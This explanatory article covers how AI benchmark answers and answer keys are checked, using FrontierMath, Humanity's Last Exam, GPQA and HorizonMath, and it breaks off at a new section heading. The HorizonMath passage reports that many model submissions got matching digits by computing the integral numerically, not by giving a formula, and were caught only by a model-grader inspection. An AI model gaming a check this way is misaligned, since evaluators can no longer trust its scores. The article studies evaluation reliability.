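# Checking AI-written evaluation answers that people cannot understand: answer keys, model graders and cost

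## What checking an evaluation answer involves

An evaluation tests an AI system on a set of tasks. Its builders decide which results count as successes and report a score, usually the percentage of tasks solved. A benchmark is a published set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, and most claims that one language model has overtaken another are based on benchmark scores. For most of the field's history, the people who wrote the tests knew the subject better than the systems that took them, so they could write down the right answers in advance and mark against them. Benchmarks in mathematics have since moved from grade-school arithmetic to research-level questions that take experts days to solve, and language models now write some of the tasks and answers, so the people who should confirm that a task makes sense and that its recorded answer is right may no longer be able to.

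### The parts of an evaluation

Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and a grader as the logic that scores the result. A question is a candidate task until the evaluation's builders accept it. A checker is a person who judges whether a candidate task is sound. Many tasks have a reference answer, which the builders have recorded as correct, and the reference answers together make up the answer key. The grader may be a program, a person or a language model, which is then called a model grader (many researchers write "LLM-as-a-judge").

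Builders also have to choose what the grader checks. An agent, a model that acts through tools over many steps, may end its run by stating that it has booked a flight. Anthropic's guide separates the record of the run, which includes that statement, from the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the database. The guide also advises builders to keep a solution for each task that passes every grader, because this shows that the task is solvable and the graders work.

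### Three judgements

"Checking the answer" can mean deciding whether the task is well posed, whether the reference answer is right, or whether a tested model's answer is right. A checker can get any one of these judgements wrong while getting the others right.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions from mathematics to the humanities, and judged each problem separately from its reference answer. They counted a problem as valid if it was self-consistent and specific enough to have a unique or properly qualified solution, and an answer as valid if it was correct for the problem as stated, including its units and format. They used outside experts and repeated attempts by several models, and their own reviewers made the final ruling. They passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689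 undecided.

Two of their cases show the difference between a wrong answer key and a flawed question. In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. A computer science question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model plays both roles. The recorded answer was "less than 1", on the grounds that hardware introduces tiny numerical differences. The reviewers corrected it to exactly 1, as the algorithm implies. In a chemistry question, the stated molecular masses contradicted one another, so it had no correct answer.

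A grader can also misjudge a tested model's answer even when the task looks sound. Anthropic reports that on a flight-booking task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. The evaluation as written counted this as a failure.

Errors in a question or its answer key affect the score. On the text-only questions whose wording or answer Zhai and colleagues had repaired, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52%; over the whole text-only benchmark it rose from 33% to 43%. Some of the gain on the repaired questions comes from how the team found them. It treated disagreement between models and the key as one sign of a faulty question, so the original scores on those questions were bound to be low. Models also proposed some of the repairs, though experts made the final decisions. Even allowing generously for both,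 many of the recorded failures were due to faults in the benchmark.

### How hard the checking is

A checker who cannot solve a task may still be able to check its answer. Evaluation designers build some tasks to make this possible. Anthropic cites BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the open web but easy to confirm once found. A checker can confirm such answers without special help, so it matters little if the model is more capable than the checker.

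The checker could judge other answers, but only with more time than the evaluation allows. Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* gives the example of a book summary. Anyone can reject gibberish, but the checker may have to read the book before judging a coherent summary. That check takes hours, even though a model produces the summary in seconds. More money helps with these answers because it pays for more of the checker's time.

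Some answers are too advanced for the checker to follow at all. Huyen observes that most people can tell when a first-grader's sum is wrong, but few can do the same for doctoral mathematics. More time does not help a checker who lacks the concepts. Tools such as algebra systems and AI assistants let people check more answers, but the checker still has to use the tool correctly, interpret its output and trust it.

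How hard an answer is to check depends on both the answer and the checker, so the claim that "humans cannot check this" is incomplete without stating which humans and how much time they have. Checkers can also easily misjudge the difficulty themselves. A checker who has run out of time or doesn't understand a fluent answer can still find it convincing and approve it.

### Three ways of scoring

Tom Adamczewski, an engineer who builds benchmarks at the research organisation Epoch AI, sorts benchmarks by whether a program, a language model or a person scores them.

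A scoring program is an algorithm that contains no language model, and Adamczewski says basically all traditional benchmarks are scored this way. In Huyen's example, a model is asked for a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The scoring program runs the function on 15 and 20 and rejects it unless it returns 5. Adamczewski's benchmark, MirrorCode, uses the same method for far larger tasks. The model must write a program that behaves exactly like an existing one, using the existing program's documentation and a copy it can run without seeing the source code.

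Model graders check answers that no simple test can. APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in corporate law, consulting and investment banking, gives its model grader a detailed rubric, under which an answer might lose a point for failing to state whether a data breach violated a particular clause. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, finds rubrics this detailed believable. He is much less sure about models that make loose qualitative judgements about other models' work.

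Human graders used to be too expensive for benchmarks with a thousand questions. Adamczewski thinks they may make sense now that some tests consist of a single large output that costs tens of thousands of dollars to produce. The Remote Labor Index already uses them. Its graders look at the work a customer accepted for a real freelance job and judge whether the AI's version would probably have satisfied the same customer. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, two judges mark every proof against a rubric and then argue over the result. An AI system's anonymous entry has been marked there alongside those of the students.

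Anthropic's guide describes the trade-offs between three ways of checking answers. Programs are cheap and reproducible but reject valid answers that arrive in an unexpected form. Models are flexible, but their verdicts vary between runs and need calibration against people. People are the "gold standard", though slow and expensive, but this assumes they can follow the answer. Each method checks only whether the tested model's answer meets the standard the builders set. If the answer key is wrong, a program that compares answers with it will repeat the same error on every run.

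### True passes and false passes

A grader can fail by rejecting a correct answer or by accepting a wrong one. The true-pass rate is the share of correct answers that it accepts. The false-pass rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the statistical terms sensitivity, which is the true-pass rate, and specificity, which is one minus the false-pass rate. Its worked example is a model grader that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. Suppose such a grader marks 100 answers, of which 40 are in fact correct:

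| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Wrong answers | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

The grader accepts 36 of the 40 correct answers, a true-pass rate of 90%, and 18 of the 60 wrong answers, a false-pass rate of 30%. It is right about 78 of the 100 answers, but it gives a score of 54% to a model whose real score is 40%, and a third of the answers it accepts are wrong.

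The size of the error depends on the model under test. If *c* is the real share of correct answers, *T* the true-pass rate and *F* the false-pass rate, the reported score is *Tc* + *F*(1 − *c*). With the rates above, the reported score is too high for any model whose real score is below 75% and too low for any model above that. A better model with 90 correct answers would score 84%, so its real lead of 50 points would shrink to 30. The two models stay in the same order as long as the grader's rates are the same for both. If the grader is more lenient towards one model's answers, the order can change.

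Filling in such a table requires knowing which of the 100 answers are correct. If no checker can tell, nobody can measure the two rates directly.

### The four conditions of a "post-comprehension regime"

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, give a name to the situation in which ordinary benchmarks can no longer measure significant improvement in the best models. They call it the post-comprehension regime, and they say that one or more of four conditions hold in it:

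1. People cannot reliably write questions that are hard enough for the best models.
2. Ground truth is unavailable: a model may propose a reference answer, but people cannot practically verify it.
3. People cannot evaluate an answer as a whole.
4. Difficulty labels lose their meaning, because people cannot tell a hard question from an ambiguous or ill-posed one.

The paper's introduction describes the shift as already under way, but the appendix defending the conditions claims only that each is likely to hold as AI advances. Since any one condition is enough for the label, it is more useful to ask which conditions hold now, and in which fields.

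People can still write hard questions, though by a smaller margin. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of problems that were unsolved when mathematicians contributed them, each with a program to verify a solution. Mathematics has plenty of unsolved problems, but according to Burnham, ideas for problems that are both interesting and checkable by program are scarce. In software, Adamczewski meant MirrorCode to be very hard, but found before releasing it that models could already do many of its early tasks. He can still make the tasks larger, in principle up to programs of tens of millions of lines. So the condition fails in both fields, but question-writers now misjudge how hard their questions are, and each new question costs more.

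How often people can verify a reference answer varies widely by field. Among the questions in Humanity's Last Exam that did not pass the first review, Zhai and colleagues judged about 37% of the mathematics answers and 38% of those in biology and medicine to be wrong, and left fewer than 4% undecided in either field. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they could confirm fewer than 30% of the answers and left roughly two-thirds to three-quarters undecided. These figures show what one team could verify, and that team chose to be conservative in fields where correctness is hard to establish. Specialists might settle many of the undecided cases, but a benchmark's builder would still have to find and pay them.

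Long research reports that draw on many sources are already hard to evaluate as a whole. *DeepFact* (2026) describes one-time expert labels as a fragile standard for the claims in these reports, because experts make mistakes even in ordinary literature reviews, the reports are so long that oversights are hard to avoid, and too few people are qualified on any one topic for it to be practical to have several of them settle disagreements. Where a good test exists, people can check software without reading it, for example by comparing the output of 100,000 lines of a model's code with that of the original program. Olympiad proofs are short enough for two judges to read in full, but a 50-page proof may not be.

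People already mistake broken questions for hard ones, at least in exam-style benchmarks. The faulty questions in Humanity's Last Exam looked hard because models kept failing them. Experts found and repaired 1,143 of these questions, so they can still tell broken questions from hard ones in many cases, but only after considerable work and after the benchmark had been in use for some time. Anthropic's rule of thumb for people building evaluations is that when a frontier model fails a task on every one of many trials, the task is more often broken than beyond the model's ability.

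### Why models write the tasks and the answers

Unlike experts, models are plentiful, fast and cheap. Adamczewski guesses that AI roughly doubles his speed in building a benchmark, though he was reluctant to give an estimate because people estimate such things badly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote all the code for a benchmark of chess puzzles, while Burnham looked at the puzzles and described what was wrong with them. Models have been weaker at proposing tasks. Both men complained that the suggestions showed poor taste, though Adamczewski found them useful as a long list to pick from and saw newer models make better ones.

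When no available person can solve a task, no person can write its reference answer, so a model's attempt is the only candidate. Marro and colleagues therefore have models write both questions and answers, and have people judge only specific claims of error. They state that a model-generated "ground truth" does not on its own give the people verifying it any foundation. A score computed against such an answer measures agreement with the model that wrote it, not correctness, unless independent evidence shows that the answer is right.

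## Finding out whether the checkers can detect errors

Many faults in a hard task are visible only to someone who knows its field. Suppose a candidate task asks how many solutions the equation *x*² = 1 has. In ordinary arithmetic there are two, 1 and −1. In arithmetic modulo 15, which keeps only the remainder after division by 15, there are four, because 4 and 11 also work (4² is 16 and 11² is 121, and both leave a remainder of 1). An algebraist would notice that the question doesn't specify which arithmetic to use, but a checker who remembers the equation from school would think the question was complete and approve it.

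Outsiders miss other faults for the same reason. A task may have a second valid answer that the answer key does not list. It may allow a shortcut, such as guessing the pattern from the first few cases, that gives the right answer without the reasoning the builders wanted to test. Or it may misuse a term. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and its reference answer was oganesson, an element of which laboratories have made only a few atoms. Oganesson is in the noble-gas column of the periodic table, so the answer looks clever to an outsider. But chemists expect it to be a reactive solid, so "noble gas" would be the wrong term for it.

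When a review finds few errors, the low count does not show whether the tasks are sound or the reviewers could not detect what was wrong with them.

### FrontierMath: from 1 in 20 to 42%

FrontierMath is a benchmark of mathematics problems with known answers, separate from the similarly named collection of unsolved problems that Epoch AI publishes. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, announced hundreds of original problems developed with more than 60 mathematicians. Each answer is a large number or other exact object that a script can compare with the key, and the chance of guessing it is below 1%. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Second reviewers then rechecked a random subsample and found errors that needed correction in about 1 problem in 20. Besiroglu and colleagues compared this with the error rate of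 ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, and promised more expert review and larger rewards for people who reported errors.

Few people may be able to do this checking. The announcement also included a remark from Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, who looked at some of the problems and said that none were really in his area and that he had no idea how to solve them.

About four months later, a former competitor at the International Mathematical Olympiad read the first of the public example problems, on Artin's primitive root conjecture, and noticed within about five minutes that a formula in it made no sense. The problem's author agreed, and Epoch fixed the formula, but the author thought it was too strong to call the whole problem nonsense, since models had apparently worked out what he meant. The expert reviewers had missed the error, and so had every mathematician who had looked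 at the example since. Epoch keeps all but twelve of the problems private, which keeps them out of training data but also prevents outside readers from finding errors in them.

The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists more errors found in January 2026. One problem in Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, had a faulty grading script. When Epoch regraded old answers, it found that five configurations of OpenAI's models had solved the problem. Another Tier 4 problem was misstated, as was one of the public problems. Several models had correctly answered the public problem as written, giving 281718171540, but the scoring script marked them wrong. Two solvers are very unlikely to give the same 12-digit answer by chance. When several models agree on such an answer and it differs from the key, either they share a mistake or the key is wrong, and it is worth an expert's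 time to find out which.

On 11 May 2026 Epoch posted a notice on its page for *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. An AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid. It promised a thorough human review before publishing new scores. A month later it released version 2, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives the numbers of problems corrected and removed:

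| | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Left in version 2 | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

The research-level problems in Tier 4 were no more likely to be faulty than the rest, but they seem to have been much harder to fix. Epoch dropped 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4, compared with 5 of the 128 faulty problems in the easier tiers.

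We can't tell from these figures how reliable the AI-assisted review was. A third of 350 problems is about 117, but Epoch eventually corrected or removed 147. Even if people upheld every flag, about 30 more problems must have been found through further checking or had faults that were not counted as fatal in May.

### How much the expert reviews can have caught

The gap between 1 in 20 and 42% is too large to be explained by chance in the sampling. Suppose the second reviewers had looked at only 20 problems, drawn from a set in which 42% were faulty, and could recognise every fault. The chance of their finding at most one error would be about 3 in 10,000, and a larger sample would make such a low error rate even less likely. The reviewers therefore either missed most of the errors or were counting something different.

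Epoch has described what counts as an error in similar but not identical terms. In 2024 it counted errors "requiring correction". Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) put the original estimate at 7%, slightly above the announcement's figure, and said that it covered fatal ambiguities in the statement and faults in the answer key or the verification script. In June 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch wrote of "small but critical errors". If all these phrases describe the same category, the second reviewers noticed between 12% and 17% of the faulty problems (5 or 7 out of every 42). They could have noticed all of them only if a reviewer in 2024 would have had no reason to object to about five-sixths of the problems that Epoch corrected or removed in 2026, which is unlikely if the errors were "critical". The comparison is rough, because Epoch added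 problems after 2024 and the later ones may have been faulty more often.

The first review is harder to assess because the finished benchmark does not show which problems it corrected, but its success rate has an upper limit. Of the 350 problems, 203 were sound in the end. Even if all 350 were faulty when submitted, the process before version 2 corrected at most 203 of them, or 58%. The true share must be lower, since this figure assumes that no mathematician submitted a sound problem. If half of the problems were faulty when submitted, the first review corrected 28 of 175, or 16%.

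This calculation leaves out problems that the reviewers rejected outright, and its result depends heavily on what counts as an error. If only half of the 147 faulty problems would have counted as faulty in 2024, the 16% becomes 58%. The first review probably missed a large share of the errors, but measuring that share would require going through the corrections one at a time and judging which ones a reviewer in 2024 should have raised.

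According to Epoch AI, models rank similarly on version 2 and the old version, but they all score higher on version 2, as one would expect if faulty keys mostly made all models lose points on the same problems. The errors also affected an estimate that Epoch AI had made in October 2025, using the old version, of how much of the benchmark models could solve at all. By then, 57% of the private problems in Tiers 1–3 had been solved at least once by some model, and Epoch guessed that even unlimited attempts would not raise this to 70%. It allowed 10% for errors, though it then knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%, and concluded that about 20% of the problems were too hard for the models of the time. It also ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten randomly chosen unsolved problems, and GPT-5 solved none of them.

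If about a third of the answer keys were wrong, a perfect mathematician would also have scored only about 70%. Some of the ten problems that GPT-5 failed to solve may have been flawed. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3. It is a stronger model than any that Epoch had tried in October, so the corrected key doesn't explain all of the improvement, but the ceiling that Epoch inferred was at least partly due to the benchmark itself.

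### Humanity's Last Exam: how selecting for difficulty selects errors

In chemistry and biology, calculation usually can't settle a disputed answer, so a checker has to compare the answer with the research literature. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search that literature, did this for the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that an agent called Crow looked for evidence on each answer and that independent subject experts also took part. The literature supported about 50% of the reference answers, and about 20% depended on interpretation. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted roughly 30%; FutureHouse's own figure was 29%, plus or minus 3.7 points.

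The abstract of *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) says that subject-matter experts around the world developed its questions. But The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question, and that the organisers did not require a full accuracy check. Few people, whatever their qualifications, could detect a contradiction with the literature in that time.

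The benchmark's makers responded with their own check, which they added to a revised version of their paper. Experts disagreed with 18% of the answers in a subset of questions centred on health, biology and chemistry. Using the experts' verdicts in a different way raised the figure to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. FutureHouse had looked for answers that contradicted published papers, while the benchmark's makers looked for answers that experts disagreed with. Neither measure proves that an answer is wrong, because papers and experts can both be mistaken.

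Ríos traces the errors to the way the organisers selected questions, keeping only those that the leading models of the time had failed. For example, suppose experts submit 100 questions and 10 of them have a wrong reference answer. A model that answers 80% of the 90 sound questions correctly fails 18 of them. It is also marked wrong on all 10 faulty questions, because a correct answer will not match a wrong key. The organisers therefore keep 28 questions, of which 10, or 36%, are faulty.

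With a model that answers 95% of the sound questions correctly, only four or five sound questions survive beside the same 10 faulty ones, so more than two-thirds of the benchmark is wrong, even though the experts are no more careless. If a filter keeps only the questions that models fail, faulty questions make up a larger share of what it keeps as models improve. A review that was good enough for last year's benchmark may therefore be far too weak for this year's.

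### GPQA: experts and skilled outsiders

Rein and colleagues did measure what their checkers could do when they built GPQA, an older multiple-choice benchmark in biology, physics and chemistry. They published it in 2023 with 448 questions in its main set. An expert wrote each question. A second expert in the same field tried to answer it and commented on it, the writer revised it, and a third expert tried the revised version. The second and third experts answered before they saw the writer's explanation, so they could not simply agree with it.

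Three skilled outsiders also tried each question. They had or were working towards doctorates in other fields, could use anything on the web except language models, and spent more than half an hour per question on average. They answered 34% correctly, compared with 65% for the experts and the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

The outsiders were intelligent and had time and a search engine, but they scored only a little above chance. If they had been asked to approve or reject the answer key, their approval would have been very weak evidence that it was correct. The comparison also tests the experts. If they had done no better than the outsiders, the builders would have had reason to doubt the questions or the experts' credentials.

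The experts matched the recorded answer on 65% of the questions, and the other 35% could be mistakes by the experts or faults in the questions. Rein and colleagues let the experts review their answers, and discounting the clear mistakes that the experts then acknowledged raised the figure to 74%. On the remaining 26%, a qualified person neither reached the recorded answer nor clearly admitted an error. Those are the questions to send to another expert. Agreement with the recorded answer is also weaker evidence than it seems, because two people with the same training can make the same mistake.

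### Planting errors

GPQA's design measures whether experts can answer the questions. To measure whether checkers can find errors, evaluation builders have to give them errors the builders know about.

To test the checkers, the builder starts with tasks whose answers are as certain as possible. The builder picks some of these tasks, puts one error in each, leaves the rest unchanged, and mixes them all in with the ordinary tasks for review. The detection rate is the share of planted errors that a checker finds. The builder should also count how many of the sound tasks the checker rejects, because a checker who rejects everything would have a perfect detection rate.

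A rejection should count as a detection only if the checker names the planted fault. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) observe in *FindTheFlaws* that most research on helping people supervise AI has examined whether judges reach the right verdict on a solution, and much less has examined whether they identify the error. A checker who rejects a faulty proof because the notation looks odd has reached the right verdict by accident and can't be relied on to catch the next faulty proof.

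FindTheFlaws, by Recchia and colleagues, provides ready-made material for such a test. Its five datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language with a strict grammar. Each contains questions with long worked solutions, which experts have either confirmed as correct or annotated with specific errors. For some of the datasets, the team selected flawed solutions adversarially. For others, it prompted models to insert flaws, and experts reviewed the results and sometimes rewrote them. The team concentrated on errors serious enough to make the final conclusion wrong, so the datasets suit a test of whether a checker can follow an argument. They are less useful for testing whether it can detect subtler faults, such as an ambiguous statement with a defensible answer.

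The planted errors should therefore cover the kinds the builder fears, such as a missing assumption, a second valid answer, a shortcut, a misused term, a wrong reference answer or a bug in the scoring script. Detection rates may differ widely between these kinds. A mathematician who spots missing assumptions well may never open the scoring script, and one of the errors in FrontierMath's Tier 4 was in the grader. The rates will also differ by subject, so a physicist's result on physics tasks can't be applied to the chemistry section.

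A small test gives only a rough estimate of a checker's detection rate. If a checker finds 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. If it finds 3 of 5, the estimate is also 60%, but the interval runs from about 15% to 95%, which is too wide to be of much use.

Even a rough detection rate helps estimate how many errors a review missed. If checkers find 60% of the planted errors and also find 30 real ones, a first estimate of the real total is 30 divided by 0.6, or 50, which leaves 20 still in the benchmark. If Epoch had planted errors in 2024 and learned that its second reviewers caught one in eight, it would have multiplied its error rate of 1 in 20 by eight to get 40%, a year and a half before the audit produced that figure.

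Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, because people tend to plant errors of a kind that people can recognise. Real errors from older tests avoid this problem. The 135 FrontierMath problems that Epoch corrected would, in their original wording, make an excellent test for mathematicians who have not seen them, and so would the questions in Humanity's Last Exam that Zhai and colleagues repaired. These errors probably make the test too hard, since they all got past a real review and the ones that reviewers caught are missing. The detection rate for a new batch of tasks is likely to lie between the rate for old errors and the rate for planted ones.

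### Reviewing blind

The detection rate is meaningful only if the checkers don't know which tasks contain planted errors or how many there are. People search harder than they normally would when they know that they are being tested and that half of the tasks are faulty.

Checkers should also attempt the task before they see the reference answer, as GPQA's experts did. A checker who has followed a worked solution will find its assumptions natural, while someone who starts from the question alone has to supply assumptions and may choose different ones. This is expensive for a FrontierMath problem that takes a specialist several days, and most builders will be able to afford it only for a sample. A cheaper substitute is to have checkers write down, before opening the solution, how they read the question, what they would need to assume and what form the answer should take.

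When two people review the same task, neither should see the other's notes until both have finished. This keeps a confident first reviewer from influencing the second, and allows an estimate of how many errors both missed.

### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Suppose two reviewers check the same tasks separately. The first finds 20 errors and the second finds 15, and 6 errors are on both lists. Together they have found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different errors.

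The second reviewer's list serves as a test of the first reviewer. Of the 15 errors on it, the first reviewer found 6, or 40%. If the first reviewer finds 40% of all errors, then the 20 on the first list are 40% of the total, and the total is 50. The general formula is

total ≈ (errors found by the first × errors found by the second) ÷ errors found by both,

which gives 20 × 15 ÷ 6 = 50. Since the reviewers have seen 29, about 21 are still unseen. Ecologists use the same calculation to count the fish in a lake: they catch and tag some, release them, and see how many tags turn up in a second catch.

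The estimate is imprecise because the two reviewers have only 6 errors in common. A standard correction for small numbers lowers the total to 47, and a rough 95% interval runs from the 29 errors already found to nearly 70. The formula also requires that the listed errors be real. If 5 of the first reviewer's 20 are false alarms that the second reviewer did not share, the calculation should be 15 × 15 ÷ 6, which lowers the total to 37.5. Someone therefore has to confirm the errors, and decide when two differently worded complaints describe the same one, before calculating the total.

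The more serious problem is that the formula assumes the reviewers' successes are independent, meaning that an error one reviewer has found is no easier than average for the other to find. Real errors vary in difficulty. Suppose there are 100 errors, 50 easy and 50 hard, and each reviewer finds 60% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each reviewer will find about 35 errors. On average, both will find the same 18 easy errors (36% of 50) and half of a hard one (1% of 50). The formula gives 35 × 35 ÷ 18.5, or about 66 errors in total. The reviewers have found an average of 51.5 errors between them, so they conclude that about 15 remain, when the real number is 48.5.

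The estimate comes out too low because the two reviewers keep finding the same easy errors, and the large overlap makes each of them look thorough. In the extreme case, neither reviewer has the knowledge to see some of the errors. The tasks could contain another 50 or 500 such errors, and the counts of 20, 15 and 6 would be the same. Two mathematicians from the same department with the same amount of time come close to this case. The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer looks mainly at the wording and the other mainly at the algebra, their lists will barely overlap, which raises the estimate.

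Reviewers with different training are less likely to miss the same errors. One of them can be a language model, as FrontierMath's AI-assisted review suggests, provided that people confirm what it flags and that it does not make the same errors as the models the benchmark will test. Planted errors also check the two-reviewer formula. If both reviewers missed most of the hard ones, the builder knows that the formula's estimate is a minimum.

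The detection rate matters most when a review finds no errors. If a checker who catches four errors in five reports that 100 tasks are clean, that is good evidence that the tasks contain at most one error, because the chance of missing two is 4%. If the checker catches only one error in five, the tasks could contain 13 errors and there would be about a 5% chance of missing them all.

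## Choosing tasks whose answers a program can check

If checkers miss most planted errors, the builder can choose tasks whose answers are easier to check. Some answers take a lot of work to find but very little to check, which researchers call the generator-verifier gap.

Suppose a task asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. A person who divides 8,051 by each prime in turn, starting with 2, will find the factor 83 on the 23rd attempt. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The difference in effort increases with the size of the numbers. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but no published method would recover well-chosen primes of that size from their product within a lifetime on today's computers.

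The person who writes the checking program doesn't need to know how the model found the factors, but does need to understand the task. A program that only multiplies the two numbers will accept 1 × 8,051, so the person has to notice that the task is trivial unless both factors must be greater than 1, and make the program test for that.

### Objects that nobody has found

FrontierMath: Open Problems applies this idea to unsolved mathematics. One of its problems was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. A program can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly, but finding such a grid by blind search is hopeless because there are 2^446,224 ways to fill one in.

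Other problems ask for a method that works for every whole number, but no program can test infinitely many cases. For these, Epoch AI asks for an algorithm and runs it on large numbers for which nobody knows a solution and a search would take too long. Success is strong evidence, but not proof, that the method works in general.

Mathematicians who contribute problems to FrontierMath also supply the programs that check the answers. A call for contributions on 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics education site, says that the complexity of the program usually determines their pay. According to *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI reviews the code and tests the programs on variants of the problems that have known solutions. Its changelog records that it still removed two problems in July 2026 because their programs would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough. One asked for an algorithm that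 decides whether a knot can be undone by passing the string through itself once.

A program can confirm that an object has the required properties, but it usually can't confirm that no such object exists. If a problem asks for an object that nobody can ever build, every model will fail it, however capable. Epoch AI guesses that very likely at least 10% of the problems in its benchmark, and probably less than 40%, are impossible in this way. The benchmark had 50 problems in July, so between 5 and 20 of them may be impossible. We can therefore learn something about a model from a problem it solves, but little from any single problem it fails to solve.

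The program's check also doesn't show whether a human or an AI did the work. In August 2026 an Anthropic researcher reported a Hadamard matrix of order 668 and credited three people and Claude. Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI. The day before, it had marked another problem as solved by humans, although one member of the team that solved it said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning. In September Epoch added a third label, "human + AI", and applied it to several problems.

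### Formulas that match to 20 digits

HorizonMath is a public benchmark of 113 math problems. Of these, 103 are unsolved and 10 have known solutions for calibration. Most ask for an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can so far only compute approximately. Others ask for an object that nobody has found, or for one that beats a published record (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*).

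One such number, about 1.77425, is the value of an integral from a physics calculation. GPT-5.4 Pro proposed the formula Γ(1/4)²/(8√π) + Γ(3/4)²/√π, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The checking program computes the formula and the integral separately and accepts the formula if the two values agree to 20 decimal digits, or to as many as the builders have verified if that is fewer. For this formula, the values agreed to 140 digits.

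Matching digits don't prove that a formula is correct. The number *e* to the power π√163, for example, lies within a trillionth of a whole number without being one. Wang and colleagues therefore treat formulas that pass the check as high-confidence conjectures. A short formula that a model has derived is very unlikely to match 20 digits by coincidence, but a coincidence is more likely if the model has tried millions of formulas until one fitted. To discourage such searches, the benchmark shows the model at most five significant figures.

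Cheating is a more serious problem than coincidence. A submission can calculate the integral numerically, which gives the right digits but no formula. HorizonMath uses a language model to inspect each submission for forbidden operations. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 8 of the 113 problems, but another 43 of its submissions had the right digits but failed this inspection. Without the inspection, its score would have been about 45% instead of 7%, so the score depends heavily on a model grader even though a program does all the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the grader may miss subtle loopholes or reject unusual but legitimate answers.

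The best model tested, GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum setting, solved 13 problems, 7 from the calibration set and 6 that had been unsolved. Experts in the relevant fields checked all six new results, including the three that GPT-5.4 Pro had also found.

### Open problems with no object to check

Most open problems in mathematics ask for a proof of a general statement, which no single object would settle. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom give this as their main objection to the two benchmarks above. Their own benchmark consists of 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, selected the 68 from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty.

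The first problem in the catalogue shows why such a conjecture lacks the gap. Erdős considered sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} qualifies, but {1, 2, 3} doesn't, because 1 + 2 = 3. If a set contains the first *n* powers of 2, starting from 1, its largest member is half of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found sets of *n* numbers whose largest member is about 22% of 2ⁿ, and Erdős conjectured that this fraction could never fall below some fixed positive value. A program can check any particular set, but no particular set can refute the conjecture, because the fixed value might be lower than that set's fraction. To refute it, a mathematician has to prove that the fraction can be made as small as one likes.

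FrontierMath Erdős handles such problems by requiring the model to write its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Formal proofs are still hard to find, but they are easy to check, unlike answers to the original problems. The model may prove either the conjecture or its negation, so the task can be solved even if the conjecture is false. People no longer have to follow the proof, but they must make sure that the Lean version of the conjecture means the same as the original. Bloom reviewed the 18 statements that an automated pipeline had translated for the benchmark. The other 50 came from an existing Google DeepMind library.

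In September 2026 Adamczewski and Bloom reported results for five models. Each model had one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two (3%), and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Astra also disproved Erdős's conjecture about subset sums, but this does not count towards its score because it cost $405.

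Luck doesn't explain Astra's lead of two conjectures to none, although a lead that small would normally be weak evidence that one model is better than another. Adamczewski and Bloom ran Astra again with larger budgets and different settings, and it resolved one of the two conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four. Across all attempts, it resolved 5 of the 68 conjectures, at a total cost of more than $220,000. These extra runs are not comparable with the other models' scores, because the other models did not get the same chances.

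### Reproducing a program's behaviour

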